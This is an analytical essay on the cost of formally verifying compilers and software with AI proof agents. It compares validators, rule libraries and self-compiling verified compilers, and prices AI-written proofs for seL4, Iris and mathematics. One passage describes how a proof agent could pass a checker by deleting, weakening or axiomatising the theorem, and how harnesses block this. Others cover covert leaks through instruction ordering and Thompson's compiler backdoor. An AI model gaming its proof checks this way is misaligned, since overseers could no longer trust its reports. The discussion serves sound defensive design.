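The rule that replaces one of these programs with the other is correct for lists but wrong for matrices. A rule can't be checked separately for every possible number of axes, but Arora and colleagues proved that each rule has a bound such that, if the rule is correct for every number of axes up to the bound, it is correct for any number. TensorRight calculates this bound and uses a solver to check each case up to it.

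TensorRight can also help developers extend a rule. One XLA rule merges a step that pads an input with zeros into the convolution that follows. XLA's developers restricted it to simple kinds of padding and wrote in a comment that they "cowardly refuse to think about" the rest. Arora and colleagues found a version that also covers padding between elements, and TensorRight proved it correct.

These proofs cover the rules as restated in TensorRight's language, not the C++ code that XLA uses to apply them. Guaranteeing that the running compiler is correct would also require a verified engine to apply the rules, like the one in Fiat Cryptography.

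### When the fixed cost pays off

Let F be the cost of the work done once, c the cost of applying its result to one change, and p the cost of a separate proof for one change. Over n changes, the shared method costs less when

F + n · c < n · p

which, provided that p is greater than c, means

n > F / (p − c)

| Method | Work done once (F) | Work per optimised program (c) | What requires new proof work |
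|---|---|---|---|
| Verified optimiser | Proof of the optimiser | None | A change to the optimiser |
| Verified validator | Proof of the validator | One check | A kind of optimisation that the validator can't follow |
| Rule library | Proofs of the engine and the first rules | None | A new rule |
| Separate proofs | None | A full proof, p | Every change |

In Tristan and Leroy's project, F was one person-year and c was at most 0.83 seconds of computing, which is negligible next to a hand-written proof. They did not measure p, but the proof effort for the new seL4 system call, up to one person-week, can serve as a rough substitute. With 48 working weeks in a year, the validators would save as much effort as they required after about 48 optimised programs, and a compiler can process that many functions in moments.

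AI-written proofs raise the break-even point. At Trivet's average of $1.47 per proof and the seL4 estimates of $140,000 to $240,000 per person-year, it is between about 95,000 and 163,000 programs. The true figure may well be lower, because Trivet's optimisations involved only short pieces of integer code, and a proof about a whole reordered function would probably cost more. AI could also help build the validator, which would reduce F.

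A validator may still save time even where it doesn't save money. Trivet needed about 11 minutes per proof, so 100,000 proofs run one after another would take more than two years. The same number of validator checks would take less than a day, even if each were as slow as the slowest in Tristan and Leroy's tests. A developer could run the proofs in parallel, but a loop in which each change builds on the last would have to wait for each proof.

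The formula also assumes that the validator accepts every correct change. If it rejects a share q of them, and each of those then needs a separate proof, the threshold becomes

n > F / ((1 − q) · p − c)

When c is negligible, a validator that rejects a third of correct changes has to handle 50% more changes than one that rejects none before it saves as much effort as it took to build.

Separate proofs make the most sense when a program will have few versions. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had AI agents prove that individual Ethereum programs meet a high-level description of what they should do. These programs come from several compilers and sometimes from hand-written assembly, so no single verified compiler would cover them. Nobody can change their code after deployment, so one proof lasts for the life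 of the program. The proofs still share some work through a 49,000-line library, which includes lemmas about instruction sequences that the main Ethereum compiler puts into every program.

### A verified compiler that compiles itself

Each of these methods still leaves some proof work for later changes. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who worked on Fiat Cryptography and CryptOpt, has proposed a loop in which the compiler's own improvement would need no further proof work. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (Chlipala, 2026), he argues that compilers are a good place to study self-improvement safely because they have a clear definition of correctness and matter economically. Compilers such as XLA produce the code that runs on AI hardware, so better compilers mean that companies need fewer data centres.

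The proposal depends on a compiler being a program that takes an input and produces an output, so a theorem about all programs applies to it too. Let S be the compiler's source code, written in the language it compiles. The argument has three steps.

1. Engineers prove that S describes a correct compiler, meaning that its output always behaves like its input. They also obtain a first executable version, C₀, that provably behaves as S prescribes.
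2. C₀ compiles S and produces a new executable, C₁. Since C₀ is correct, C₁ behaves as S prescribes, so C₁ is a correct compiler too.
3. The same reasoning takes C₁ to C₂, and any Cₖ to Cₖ₊₁. By induction, every later version is correct.

The engineers do the difficult mathematics about what programs mean only in the first step. After that, the one-time proof effort F is complete, and the proof effort per version, c, is zero however many versions follow.

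CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML, already compiles itself. Most verified compilers can't compile themselves. CompCert accepts C but is written in Rocq's language. Fiat Cryptography accepts part of Rocq's language, but that part is too limited to express the compiler.

Self-compilation also addresses an attack that Ken Thompson described in 1984. An attacker alters a compiler so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles a certain program and the same alteration whenever it compiles itself. The attacker then restores the original source code. The back door survives every recompilation, but the source code contains no trace of it. A proof about the source code alone would not expose the attack, so the induction has to start from an executable that has also been proved correct.

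CakeML falls short of the self-improving system that Chlipala has in mind because it lacks large-scale search and parallelism. Verified compilers so far have searched through few possible programs, whereas engineers who speed up AI software try many designs because they can't go straight to the best one. A larger search would take a lot of computation, so the compiler itself would have to run across many processors, as AI training does, and few compilers of any kind do this.

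Search can also keep the loop improving. An ordinary compiler always gives the same output for the same input. C₀ and C₁ behave alike, so they compile S to the same executable, and the loop stops improving after one turn. If the compiler instead searches for as long as its time budget allows, a faster version can examine more candidates in the same time.

### Nondeterminism and timing leaks

A searching compiler needs a specification that lets it choose among many correct outputs, and Chlipala warns that this freedom is dangerous. In his example, an email server's specification allows it to list a user's messages in any order. The server could order an employee's messages according to the contents of the boss's inbox, which would leak the boss's secrets to the employee while still meeting the specification.

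A compiler that serves many customers has the same problem. If it can put two instructions in either order without affecting the result, it could use their order to signal one bit of another customer's source code. A function with a hundred such pairs could carry a hundred bits and still pass a translation validator.

Fixing the outputs doesn't close every leak. A server's reply time may depend on somebody else's data. Even when the total time is constant, the timing of the server's memory writes may vary, and a spy running a program on the same machine may be able to observe it. The processor vulnerabilities Spectre and Meltdown belong to this family. A specification that mentions only inputs and outputs allows all these leaks.

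Chlipala proposes writing a list of behaviours in advance, each fully determined and safe, and letting the system pick one, so that it "gets to surprise us exactly once". He and his colleagues have used a similar rule to prove that compilers introduce no timing leaks. Each run of the compiler must settle on one deterministic behaviour, and only non-secret data may influence the choice. This rule may be hard to combine with the two missing features. When many processors search in parallel against a time limit, the winning program can depend on which processor finishes first, which can depend on what else the machine is doing.

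In a reply to a reader, Chlipala also explains why the loop would never need a stronger logic. Its designers can settle on one deductive system at the start, including the rules for writing formulas and proofs and the procedure for checking them. Each new version then comes with a proof in that system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists, so nobody has to invent a new system along the way or prove it consistent.

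### Optimisations outside the verified space

Each of these methods covers only some kinds of changes. Tristan and Leroy's validators can check changes that move instructions within a block or across branches, but not changes that move computations out of a loop, a common way to speed up numerical code. CryptOpt's checker rejects any program that contains a jump. TensorRight can't express operations that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory, such as reshaping it. Trivet handles integer instructions, but not memory access or floating-point arithmetic.

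These gaps matter especially for AI software, because GPU kernels spend most of their time on floating-point arithmetic and moving data through memory. Reordering floating-point additions can change the last digits of the result, so such code needs either rules that preserve every rounding step or a proven error bound. An equivalence checker doesn't provide such a bound.

New algorithms are harder still to validate. AlphaEvolve's 48-step method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices is so different from the textbook method that a validator comparing expressions by structure would reject it. A computer can easily check that case by expanding both methods and comparing the results. But this doesn't work for two sorting methods that loop over lists of any length and take different branches for different data. Somebody has to prove that each of them sorts, which takes effort p.

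The loop requires this proof effort only once per algorithm, however often the algorithm is used. Once the new sorting method is proved to return the same result as the old one, the replacement can be added to the rule library, and a verified engine can apply it wherever the old method appears.

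## Pricing AI-written proofs of software

Whether a validator or a rule library is worth building depends on p, the cost of a separate proof. In 2026 AI agents began to write whole libraries of difficult proofs without human help. Their developers have published timings and prices, which we can use to roughly estimate p for AI-written proofs.

### How a proof agent works

A proof agent is a language model that can edit files and gets its proofs checked by a proof assistant. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) built one called Aria out of Claude Code and describe it in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They illustrate it with the tiny theorem that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

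1. The agent reads the theorem and the definitions and lemmas around it, then writes a complete proof into the file. In the example it makes a mistake and uses the assumption P to prove the goal Q.
2. Rocq runs the proof one step at a time and stops at the first step that fails.
3. A program around the agent, which Kan and colleagues call the harness, returns the line number, the error message and the open goal, here Q.
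4. The agent revises the proof and submits it again. The loop ends when the kernel accepts the proof, or after 30 failed attempts.

The model keeps the same conversation through all its attempts at a lemma, so it can avoid repeating a dead end. Some tactics search forever without producing an error, so the harness stops any tactic after 300 seconds and reports the timeout as it would an error.

An agent that can edit the file could also pass the kernel's check without proving the original theorem. It could delete the theorem, weaken its statement, assume it as an axiom, or close the proof with a command that makes Rocq accept it unproved. Kan and colleagues' harness blocks such edits and checks after every turn that the original statement is still there. A verification-gated loop would need the same protection, because the agent proposing a change has an incentive to prove the easiest theorem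 it can.

Earlier systems gave the model much less freedom. Most predicted one tactic at a time and searched through the resulting partial proofs, or split each theorem into subgoals by a fixed procedure. ASTactic proved 12.2% of 13,137 Rocq theorems in 2019, and COPRA proved 48.3% of 118 theorems from CompCert in 2024. Kan and colleagues, who collected these figures, point out that the benchmarks contained little concurrency or shared memory, which make many proofs about real systems hard.

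Kan and colleagues credit Aria's success to letting the agent choose its own approach, but they also used a much newer model than the earlier systems, so their results can't separate the two causes. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) offers some evidence that letting a model work in a loop helps. In the benchmark, a model receives a specification in Lean and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. Under the benchmark's original procedure, with the models' reasoning switched off, newer models from US companies did about as well as their predecessors. Scores rose sharply when Yao let the models work in a loop and search Lean's mathematical library, and they rose further with more calls to the model. With 50 calls per problem, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 problems.

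Yao also tried putting one agent in charge of several others. The best version solved more problems of medium difficulty and used fewer tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. On the hardest problems, a single agent working without interruption did better.

### Aria's results on Iris

Kan and colleagues tested Aria mainly on Iris, a Rocq library for proving properties of programs whose threads share memory. Many verification projects build on Iris, including RustBelt, the first formal safety proof for the core of the Rust language. An Iris proof has to account for every order in which the threads might act, and Kan and colleagues write that a single lemma can take an expert hours or days.

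Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs of all 4,257 fully proved lemmas in Iris's four core modules and left the statements and definitions in place. Aria, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, proved every lemma without internet access or any way to recover the deleted proofs from the project's history. They repeated the experiment on three other libraries, and Aria proved everything there too.

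| Library | Lemmas | Accepted at first attempt | Most retries for one lemma | Mean model time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core modules | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 | 321 seconds |
| RustBelt's proofs about Rust's standard library | 217 | 73% | 13 | 706 seconds |
| reglang, on regular languages | 318 | 75.5% | 6 | – |
| Three files of Iris not yet in its Lean version | 72 | 90.3% | 1 | 97 seconds |

Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of the reglang theorems.

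The Iris core took about 380 hours of model time, or 16 days with the lemmas proved one after another. The slowest lemma took 4.7 hours, and one reglang theorem took 5.8. When the statements are fixed in advance, an agent can prove one lemma while assuming the others, so a hundred agents could have divided the work and finished in about five hours, the time the slowest lemma took. A loop that repairs proofs after each change could be sped up in the same way whenever the change left the statements the same.

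In the Lean experiment, splitting the proofs into smaller lemmas barely changed the total work. Aria took 97 seconds per lemma in Lean and 149 in Rocq, but the Lean version uses 72 lemmas to state the same facts that the Rocq version states in 49, so the totals were 1.9 and 2.0 hours. Splitting the lemmas did raise the share of proofs that succeeded at the first attempt from 75.5% to 90.3%, which makes the time for any one lemma easier to predict.

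The choice of model mattered most on long proofs. Kan and colleagues gave 40 lemmas with short proofs to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. It proved all of them but took about seven times as long as Opus 4.7. On lemmas with proofs longer than about fifty lines, Kimi K2.6 often failed after 30 attempts, while Opus 4.7 reliably wrote correct proofs of more than two hundred lines.

Iris is public, so the model's training data may have included the original proofs. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, Aria's proofs differ from the originals. The 72 lemmas in Lean also had no existing Lean proofs to memorize, though Rocq proofs of the same facts existed.

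The experiments ran on a flat-rate subscription, so they measure time and not price.

### Two studies on seL4

Two other studies tried AI on seL4, with far smaller models than Aria's. The 77.6% success rate mentioned earlier comes from He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. They trained models on 26,081 seL4 theorems to suggest the next step of a proof. Their system generates 128 suggestions at a time, tries each one in Isabelle, and continues from the most promising results. When Isabelle rejects a step, the system tries to repair it, for example by replacing a nonexistent lemma with one that has a similar name. If the search fails, the system passes the best partial proofs to Sledgehammer.

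Much of the efficiency comes from discarding bad partial proofs early. For one theorem about adding signed numbers, the model generated 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and automatic tools found counterexamples to 52.3% of the rest, which left about 2,250 to explore.

The success rate was much lower for long proofs than the headline rate. The system proved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose original proofs exceed ten lines, so the theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines of proof in the test. He and colleagues also simulated a person and the system working together by giving the system the first part of each original proof and asking it to finish. They estimate that this would save 71.1% of the expert's effort. That estimate assumes that all lines are equally hard and that the expert writes the first part correctly, which may be the difficult part.

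In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model, AutoReal-Prover, to write the whole proof of an seL4 theorem in one pass, without feedback from Isabelle. They had another model explain what each step of the existing proofs achieves, and trained AutoReal-Prover on about 200,000 of these explanations. AutoReal-Prover is small enough for a company to run on its own machines. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the parts of the seL4 proof that the project marks as important.

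The two success rates don't show which method is better, because they were measured on different theorems. Selene, an earlier method that prompts a general-purpose model with a few example proofs, scored 27.06% on a set of selected seL4 theorems with GPT-4, but 5.6% when He and colleagues ran it on their own set with GPT-4o. He and colleagues did not compare their system with a general coding agent that could read the whole seL4 repository and work for hours. That set-up succeeded on Iris, so their results probably understate what AI could do on seL4 by the end of 2026.

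They can still illustrate how an unreliable prover would affect a verification-gated loop. Suppose a change requires ten theorems to be proved again, and the prover succeeds on each with probability 77.6%, independently of the others. It would prove all ten only 8% of the time (0.776¹⁰), so the loop would reject 92% of correct changes of that size. At 95% per theorem, the loop would accept 60% of them. A loop therefore needs a prover that almost never fails, or a stronger and more expensive one to use when the first fails.

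Waiting time has the same problem. The system built by He and colleagues took 139 minutes per successful proof on average, but 58.4% of the proofs took less than 10 minutes and 80.8% took less than two hours. A change that depends on ten theorems can't go into service until the last one is proved. If ten agents work on them at once, the chance that all of them finish within two hours is 0.808¹⁰, or about 12%.

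### The price of a proof goal

Xu and colleagues estimated what AI-written proofs of seL4 would cost, using an agent called AxProverBase that costs an average of $12.6 per problem across several benchmarks. At that rate, the 70,000 goals in seL4's finished proof would cost about $0.9 million, and the 140,000 distinct goals in its whole history would cost about $1.8 million. These estimates cover only language model fees.

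Xu and colleagues also quote prices for other agents, and the spread of those prices matters more than the estimate. The table shows each price applied to 70,000 goals and also includes Trivet, the agent that proved compiler optimisations in Lean.

| Agent | Problems | Cost per problem | Cost of 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivet | Optimisations of integer code | $1.47 | $0.1 million |
| AxProverBase | Several benchmarks | $12.6 | $0.9 million |
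| Numina Lean Agent | Putnam mathematics competition, 2025 | about $50 | $3.5 million |
| Aleph | Putnam competition problems | $68 | $4.8 million |
| Archon | Research-level mathematics | $975 | $68 million |

Most goals in a software proof are much easier than a competition problem, so the lower rows are a poor guide to the cost of proofs for seL4. Xu and colleagues argue that verifying software can still cost more than one would expect from the benchmark prices, because a verification project has so many goals and they are revised repeatedly.

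The estimate also depends on the unit, because AxProverBase's price is for a whole problem and a goal in Xu and colleagues' count may be much smaller. The dataset that He and colleagues used has 29,125 seL4 theorems. At $12.6 each, proving them would cost about $370,000, well under half of the estimate based on goals.

The 11 person-years of hand-written proof would cost $1.5 million to $2.6 million at the salaries used for seL4 earlier. Replacing people with AI at $12.6 a goal would have saved less than two-thirds of that. The saving is probably larger, because the repository has grown far beyond the 2009 proof and paying people to extend it added to the cost.

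Agents can also become cheaper without any change to the model, by making fewer tool calls. Each time an agent uses a tool, it sends the model the whole conversation so far. If every call adds 2,000 tokens, an agent that makes 40 calls sends 1.64 million tokens, while one that makes 10 calls sends 110,000, about a fifteenth as many. AI companies charge less for text they have recently processed, so the cost falls by a smaller factor.

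Xu and colleagues' tree-editing agent, AoA, saves money this way and also leaves small steps to automatic provers. To show that inserting x into a search tree adds x and loses nothing, the model only has to propose an induction on the tree. It can then mark the empty-tree case as obvious, and the automatic provers find the details. AoA used 2.9 to 6.9 times fewer tokens than Amazon's Isabelle agent and cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less on problems that both solved. It also proved 89.2% of the goals in a program-verification benchmark. If the same saving applied to AxProverBase, the estimate for seL4 would fall to between $0.2 million and $0.8 million.

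In a self-improvement loop, the cost of proving the whole kernel comes once, but the cost of repairing proofs recurs. Suppose a local optimisation disturbs ten lemmas. New proofs of them would cost between $15 and $126 at Trivet's and AxProverBase's prices, and would take 54 minutes one after another at Aria's average speed. A person-week, the upper limit for the new seL4 system call, costs about $2,900 to $5,000 at the salaries used earlier. On these figures, AI-written repairs are at least 20 times cheaper for changes that don't alter the statements of the lemmas.

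### Proofs that 123 libraries do not crash

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, applied proof agents to existing software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each has one or more entry points, small programs that pass a string of bytes to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points for every input below 64 MB. Each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The guarantee applies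 to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the existing fuzz tests could be converted into specifications automatically, so nobody had to write 239 specifications by hand. Claude wrote the proofs within a few weeks. They total 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), or about 750,000 lines per entry point. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, which may include versions that Claude later replaced.

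One proof of about 630,000 lines covers 391 lines of C, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 19 for seL4. Much of the difference arises because the seL4 team reasoned mainly about C, whereas Claude reasoned about machine instructions, and a short C program can compile to thousands of them. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

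One person working at the seL4 team's rate of 14,000 to 18,000 lines a year would need 10,000 to 13,000 years to write 180 million lines. That figure is a poor measure of the labour saved, because people would have looked for general lemmas that made the proofs hundreds of times shorter. Claude's output shows that length no longer limits what somebody can afford to prove, though a computer still has to check every line.

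Token use fell over the course of the project, as later proofs reused earlier work and newer models replaced older ones. Both trends would help a self-improvement loop, which repeatedly proves properties of the same software. For example, a general lemma about how memory behaves can be reused for every later version of a program.

Attempting the proofs also exposed bugs, because a program that can crash cannot be proved crash-free until somebody fixes the code. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

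A no-crash theorem is much weaker than full correctness. A decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, and neither would a GPU kernel that multiplied matrices wrongly. Some fuzz tests also assert something about results, such as that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, and for those entry points the theorem covers the assertion too. Without such assertions, a verification-gated loop that required only this theorem would reject changes that corrupt memory but accept changes that silently give wrong answers.

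In one of the project's stronger proofs, Claude showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. This is much closer to what a self-improvement loop would need to prove when it rewrites a library for speed. But most of the software around an AI model has no exact public standard like the one for zlib.

When a self-improvement loop verifies compiled code, the compiler drops out of the trusted base, so a compiler bug can't undermine the theorem. However, a new compiler version or a small edit to the source can change many instructions at once. The theorem stays the same, but a one-line edit may require replacing parts of a 600,000-line proof.

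### Verifying a borrow checker and a compiler

Prices per lemma leave out the work of planning a verification project, so figures for whole projects are a useful check. Claude sped up the work on the Move borrow checker by an estimated four to five times. The gain would be the same if a fifth to a quarter of the work stayed at human speed and AI did the rest instantly. The gain per lemma can be far larger, since Aria proves in five minutes what may take an expert hours. Deciding what to prove, and in what order, may already take up much of the time in projects like this one.

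The research organisation Basis used AI to produce a verified compiler, an experiment closer to the kind of self-improvement that Chlipala has proposed. He replied that days per compiler is too slow. At three days per version, a loop that did nothing else would produce about 120 versions a year. In Chlipala's own scheme, later versions need no new proof, so each takes only as long as the search for faster code.

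Whether proofs that take days per version are too slow for other software depends on how often worthwhile changes appear. A three-day proof would hardly matter to a team that finds one better GPU kernel a month, especially if the team tested the kernel in the meantime. If an automated search found a better kernel every hour, the team would have to choose which ones to verify.

### Unfamiliar software and false lemmas

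Aria benefited greatly from the more than a decade that experts had spent refining Iris, which meant each lemma was true, useful and close to others with similar proofs. Kan and colleagues found that the agent often looked for a similar lemma and adapted its proof. They prohibited it from importing more modules because the ones the experts had chosen were enough. The seL4 team started without such help and had to work out the kernel's invariants itself.

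The 321-second average also leaves out failures, because there weren't any. In a verification-gated loop, some proposed changes are wrong, and some lemmas about them are false. Aria needed 1.51 attempts per lemma on average, so one attempt took about 213 seconds. An agent that gave up on a false lemma after 30 attempts would spend about 1.8 hours on it, 20 times as long as on a true one. If one lemma in five were false, the average time per proved lemma would rise from 321 seconds to about 1,900.

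Testing can avoid much of that waste. He and colleagues use tools to search for counterexamples before they attempt a proof, and a loop can do the same with every new lemma. A candidate GPU kernel that fails on random matrices need not go to the prover. The remaining false lemmas would be those that fail only on rare inputs, such as the ones that cause the overflow in the summing routine.

AI provers also do worse on unfamiliar code, though the evidence is mixed. A system by He and colleagues proved 89.0% of test theorems from the same parts of seL4 as its training data, but 69.8% of theorems from other parts. Zhang and colleagues' AutoReal-Prover, also trained on seL4, did slightly better on 451 theorems from three cryptography-related projects (53.88%) than on seL4 itself, though those theorems may be easier. A new AI chip, with its own instructions and no existing library of proofs, would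 be less familiar than any of the code in these tests.

Changes that break an invariant are the hardest to price. seL4's reply capabilities took about a person-year, and an agent repairing the proofs after such a change would have to guess a new invariant, try to prove it, learn from the failure and guess again. Suppose it needed 20 guesses, and each required new proofs of 80 lemmas. At AxProverBase's price, the 1,600 proofs would cost about $20,000, and false lemmas might raise that to $120,000. Both are less than the $140,000 to $240,000 that a person-year costs. However, the 20 rounds must run in sequence, because each guess depends on why the last one failed. If the slowest lemma in each round took 4.7 hours, the repair would take about four days, regardless of the number of agents.

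## What AI formalisation of mathematics shows about cost

Few projects have published the cost of AI-written software proofs. Mathematicians use the same models and proof assistants and report their costs more often, so mathematics is a second source of evidence. Much of their work is autoformalisation, in which a machine turns ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs.

### Prices per problem

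Xu and colleagues collected prices for four agents, which ranged from $12.6 to $975 per problem. The cheapest, AxProverBase, solves 54% of PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition, while Aleph, at $68 per problem, solves 99.4%. The Numina Lean Agent has a budget of about $50 per competition problem, rising to $1,000 for the hardest.

These prices don't form a trend, because the agents solved different shares of different problems, and an agent that gives up on hard problems looks cheaper. Suppose AxProverBase and Aleph tried the same 100 competition problems at their average prices. AxProverBase would solve 54 for $1,260, and Aleph would solve 99 for $6,800. The 45 extra solutions would cost about $5,500, or $120 each, nearly ten times AxProverBase's average price per problem tried.

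Difficulty affects cost at least as much. *AIProver* (2026) reports a test of the Numina agent, running on Claude Opus 5, on 771 other problems with four attempts at each. The test cost $5,267, or $1.71 per attempt, about a thirtieth of the agent's usual Putnam budget.

The cost of solving open research problems varies even more from one problem to the next. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to solve ten such problems in August 2026 would have cost about $2,000, or $200 per problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost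 $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, more than 30,000 times the August average.

### The same textbook at two dates

No published series seems to track the cost of one fixed task over time. *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6* (Naskrecki, 2026) summarises the record of success rates on PutnamBench. The best systems solved 49 of 658 problems in April 2025, 86 in August 2025 and 668 of 672 in January 2026, but the record doesn't include what each system cost to run.

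Two attempts to formalise the same graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics are the closest thing to a price series. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which about 30,000 agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on a shared code base for a week and formalised all 340 of the book's main definitions and theorems. The agents used 84 billion tokens, which Gloeckle and colleagues estimate cost about $100,000, or $200 per page.

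Two months later, many of the same researchers published ATLAS, a library of 26 formalised textbooks, described in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026). According to BestHub's *How Meta's AI Consumed 183 Billion Tokens*, a second-hand summary, Claude Opus 4.6 formalised 92% of the combinatorics book on a budget of 1.2 billion tokens. That is a seventieth of the first run's total and would have cost about $1,400 at that run's average price per token.

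Taken as a trend, this would be an eightfold fall per month, which could not continue for long. More than half of the first run's tokens went to agents that never finished because of crashes and restarts, and fixing such waste saves money only once. Gloeckle and colleagues had expected to cut the cost three- to tenfold without better models. The missing 8% of the book may also be the hardest part, and the two token counts may count repeated text differently. The choice of model also mattered, since Gemini 3.1 Pro formalised only 46% of the book on the same budget.

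A second textbook, James Munkres's *Topology*, cost more to formalise the second time. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes how ChatGPT 5.2 formalised much of it in the Megalodon proof assistant. Urban's hourly cost reports cover almost three days and add up to about $890 at list prices, which suggests roughly $4,500 for the two weeks. In March and April, Urban and three colleagues formalised the book again in Isabelle. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) gives a list price of $8,895 for the second phase alone, when Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the difficult proofs.

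The price rose even though Isabelle has a larger library and better automation. The January version still had significant gaps, while the April version proved all 806 results. The last part of the work was expensive, as it was with the Putnam problems.

Tokens used per line of finished proof have fallen modestly at best. The combinatorics book took about 640,000 tokens per line of Lean, and ATLAS took about 370,000, if BestHub's total of 183 billion tokens is right. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), on a result in quantum complexity theory, reports about 238,000. But the second phase of the Isabelle project had already used only about 200,000 tokens per line in April, so differences between projects may explain the whole decline.

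### What the large projects cost

Projects can pay far less than list price because many researchers use flat-rate subscriptions. Urban spent about $100, and Bryant and colleagues about $160. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that formalising seven research papers cost about $1,200 in subscription fees, while the same tokens would have cost $13,681 at list prices. List prices are the safer basis for estimating the cost of a self-improvement loop, which would run all day and couldn't count on a consumer discount.

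Human help is harder to measure. In March 2024 Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska began formalising Viazovska's proof that a certain arrangement of spheres in eight dimensions is the densest possible. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., finished the formalisation in five days. Gauss started from a detailed human plan and about 20,000 lines of human-written Lean, so the five days cover only the last stage of a two-year project.

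The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed much less help from its organisers. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days in August 2026. The organisers wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities. The agents also built on Lean's mathematical library and on earlier human work towards the same proof.

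The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the cost of the Fermat run at about $300,000 at list prices. That is $50 per million for the run's six billion output tokens, so it may leave out the cost of the text the agents read. In the combinatorics project, output made up about a seventh of the estimated cost. If the share was the same here, the Fermat run would have cost about $2 million.

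| Project | Formal text | Time | List price | Price per theorem | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology in Megalodon | 130,000 lines | 2 weeks | about $4,500 | about $3, with gaps | Rules for the agent, two changes of priority |
| Topology in Isabelle | 85,472 lines | 24 working days | $8,895 for the second phase | $11 | 129 messages, 59 of them corrections |
| Algebraic combinatorics | 130,000 lines | 1 week | about $100,000 | $17, counting definitions | Changes to the agents' instructions, a few progress reviews |
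| Sphere packing | 60,000 lines after trimming | 5 days for the AI stage | undisclosed | – | Two years of planning and 20,000 lines |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | 11 days | $300,000 or more | $10 or more | One-line statement, occasional priorities |

In the finished projects, the last two prices per theorem are closer together than the prices per line, which range from 2 cents for Fermat to 77 cents for combinatorics. A theorem is not a fixed unit either, since the Fermat proof has about 440 lines per theorem and the combinatorics book has 22.

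OpenAI published how long the formal Navier–Stokes proof took, but no separate price for it. According to the figures Willison quotes, the agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise it in Lean, which added about a fifth to the elapsed time.

Cook compares those 17 hours with a 2005 rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a working week. He assumes research is 20 times harder to formalise, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166-page paper, and concludes that the effort required has fallen by four orders of magnitude. But he is comparing human labour with elapsed time, and OpenAI may have run many agents at once.

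The 2005 rule implies that formalising the combinatorics book by hand would take about ten person-years, or $1.5 million to $2.5 million at the salaries used earlier for seL4. At the $100,000 reported by Gloeckle and colleagues, AI would be 15 to 25 times cheaper. They say only that their cost matches or undercuts that of a human team.

### How much longer the formal text is

The de Bruijn factor is the size of a formal proof divided by the size of the informal one. Researchers usually compare the two as compressed plain text, so that blank lines and file formats don't distort the result. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) calls a factor of 4 typical and 10 not unusual. The factor for its own proof is slightly below 1, partly because other people had already formalised the theory it uses and partly because Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool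 found many of the steps.

Line counts are a rough substitute for the AI projects. The Isabelle version of *Topology* has about 11 lines for every line of the book's source file, and the Megalodon version, at 160,000 lines after the two weeks, had about 20. Assuming about 40 lines per printed page, the combinatorics book has a ratio of 6 or 7. Gloeckle and colleagues report that Gauss turned 40 pages of research on sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions into 200,000 lines, a ratio of about 125. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 2,000 lines for every line of Andrew Wiles's 129-page paper, even excluding generated boilerplate.

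The ratio rises because a research paper can cite earlier results, while a formal proof has to include whatever the library lacks. Much of the Fermat text is number theory that needs to be formalised only once, comparable to the formal description that a new chip needs.

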